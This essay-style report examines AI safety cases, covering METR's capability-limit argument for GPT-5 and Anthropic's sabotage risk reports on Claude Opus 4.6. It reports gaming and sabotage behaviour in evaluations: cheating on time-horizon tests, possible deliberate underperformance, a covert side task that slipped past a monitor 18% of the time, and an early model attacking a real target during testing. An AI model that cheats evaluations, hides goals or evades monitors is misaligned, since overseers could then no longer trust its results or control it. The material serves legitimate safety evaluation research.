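Outsiders cannot check this well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The tests also have problems. METR (2026) began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

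Anthropic's evidence of inability had been thin since at least February. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 explains that the model had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests, so the tests could no longer rule out the next level of ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. If the 16 had been a random sample, the result would still be compatible with about one in six staff thinking it could. The same staff reported a median productivity gain of 100%. On one programming test, a new scaffold more than doubled the model's performance and took it past the danger threshold. Anthropic described the model as in a "gray zone" and expected that models in the near future could well reach the next level.

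METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR objected that the staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about risk, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the argument did not account for large accelerations short of full automation. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

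Anthropic has since changed its threshold for automated AI research, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). That makes its February and September statements hard to compare, since a model can remain below the threshold either because it is still weak or because the threshold has changed.

The claim that models cannot replace researchers still held at the end of 2026. Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share of the work grew so quickly, however, that it would be rash to make the same claim about models more than a few months ahead. FutureSearch estimates about a 31% chance that Google will report crossing its threshold before the end of 2027. The claim that models cannot greatly accelerate research is already doubtful. If progress has doubled in speed, a safety margin that would have lasted eight months now lasts four.

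### Sabotage and the life of METR's 2025 argument

In August 2025, METR made an unusually clear argument from limited ability about OpenAI's GPT-5. It considered whether such a model might lead to a catastrophe by speeding up AI research more than tenfold, surviving on its own outside human control, or sabotaging its developer. METR concluded that GPT-5 and its near successors were too limited for this to be likely. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed about half the time on software tasks that take human experts that long.

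A low score would be weak evidence of inability if GPT-5 had deliberately underperformed. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks for this. AI systems read GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about training and testing. For instance, when METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, OpenAI said it had not trained the model in a way that would directly push it to hide its reasoning. METR did not verify the answers independently, so its inability argument depended partly on trusting OpenAI.

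METR also had to cover models that did not exist yet, so it projected OpenAI's trend forward and took a pessimistic figure from the range, a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and even 20 hours would be too little for catastrophe by these routes. Its experience outside the tests supported this. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made terrible mistakes when running a vending machine, and experienced programmers had taken 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them.

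By early March 2026, the central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was already about 12 hours. This was another company's model, so it did not refute a forecast about OpenAI, but the field was clearly close to the limit of METR's pessimistic projection. By May, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The argument was therefore no longer usable after about nine months, because METR could not show convincingly that a strong model's time horizon was below 20 hours.

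METR had already left sabotage out of the November assessment because it was hard to define which kinds to cover, and because a convincing answer might need much closer cooperation with the developer.

Anthropic took a broader approach from the start. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic drew its conclusion from the model's abilities, its behavior and the company's safeguards together. The report on Opus 4.6 makes four main claims:

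1. Anthropic's usual training is unlikely to produce a model with consistent, dangerous goals.
2. Tests and monitoring found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. It is too limited in unspoken reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm without the safeguards stopping it.

The first two claims belong to what Clymer and colleagues call a trustworthiness argument. The claim about hiding goals answers the objection that the test results are unreliable because the model was deceiving its testers, and the claim about planning supports a control argument. Google DeepMind's scheming case relied far more on the model's inability. If the model in Anthropic's report turned out to be more capable than expected, the case would be weaker but would not necessarily fail.

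To support the claim about hiding goals, Anthropic cites a test in which it told Opus 4.6 to complete a suspicious side task while appearing to do only its main one. The model succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic thinks a model this skilled with a real hidden goal would almost certainly be caught. That is convincing if sabotage requires many successes, since five in a row would happen about once in 5,300 tries if each is independent. It is much less convincing if a single act can do the damage, because the model succeeded nearly one time in five. Anthropic also reports that on another test, of rare and well-timed misbehavior, it elicited so little from the model that it had no confidence in the result.

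In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide its goals, and thought that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment tests. Its other major objection was that Anthropic gave very little evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of staff, made few predictions that a test could prove wrong, and had not trained the model to see how well it could learn to conceal its reasoning.

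METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is evidence of what the model did, and it was less complete than METR could have known, because nobody yet knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. The attack happened in testing, not in public use, and it does not show that the model had hidden goals. But it does show that the absence of reported incidents can be weak evidence when nobody has searched the records.

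By August 2026 Anthropic's argument about sabotage had grown to eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report's list of limitations begins with the possibility that they do. Most of the other claims concern the models' goals and the safeguards. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

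### Whether these are safety cases in the engineering sense

Safety engineers have raised a criticism that adding more grounds does not answer. Feakins and colleagues point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. That record supports using safety cases for AI only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it, and the engineers think developers have mostly borrowed the name and the diagrams.

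In other industries, engineers use the safety case to guide the design from the start, whereas work on AI concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. The cyber template gives evidence for its claim about novel attacks but no argument for why that evidence is enough. Some AI researchers have also proposed turning successful arguments into fixed standards, although engineers expect a safety case to change with the system and its use.

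AI developers can reasonably defend their reliance on tests by saying that they cannot design most of a model's abilities as engineers design a wing, but this does not justify waiting until the end of development. Feakins and colleagues suggest that developers could change the training to limit dangerous abilities, and experiments with filtered training data show that this is possible, at least for small models in biology.

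Developers can also reply that their practice has improved. Anthropic's recent reports go well beyond listing tests that a model failed, and discuss training incentives, monitoring, security and a review before the company uses a model internally. But Anthropic published the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 after launching the model, so outside reviewers could not influence the decision to release it.

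### Whether companies will make strong cases at all

A more pessimistic criticism is that no company is likely to produce a high-assurance safety case for a very powerful model, meaning a case that shows the chance of catastrophe is well under 1%. Suppose a company aims for 0.25%, and its best evidence leaves a 3% chance that the model is scheming. If it assumes that a scheming model would cause a catastrophe unless stopped, it must prove that its safeguards cut the risk twelvefold. It would also have to protect the model's weights against the most capable governments.

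Meeting such a standard might take years, and a company that stopped to meet it would fall behind its competitors. Its leaders may believe the world is safer with them in the lead than with a rival, and so continue without a convincing case. Developers used to be able to avoid this problem easily with an inability argument, because they needed neither perfect security nor proof of a model's good intentions if the model was plainly too weak to be dangerous.

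The record so far supports some of this pessimism. In May 2026, METR judged Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, three months after the company had released the model. Anthropic also released Fable 5.1 despite raising its risk rating from "very low" to "low". A low risk may be acceptable, but a company committed to high assurance would have to say in advance which rating would make it stop.

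Defenders can answer that a weak case is still worth writing. METR found the gaps in Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had written it down, and METR expected the company to revise the published report in response. Governments could also require stronger cases from every developer, which would reduce the disadvantage of being the only one to wait.

Some critics would rather have companies collect evidence of danger than write arguments for safety. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that safety cases make people reason worse. They reply that a proper safety case should gather evidence about risks throughout development, and that his complaint describes what engineers call "paper safety", in which the document merely approves a decision already made. The two sides agree more than they seem to, since a test that can only support a release is of little use to either.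 A developer can avoid running such a test by deciding beforehand what it will do if the model crosses the danger threshold.
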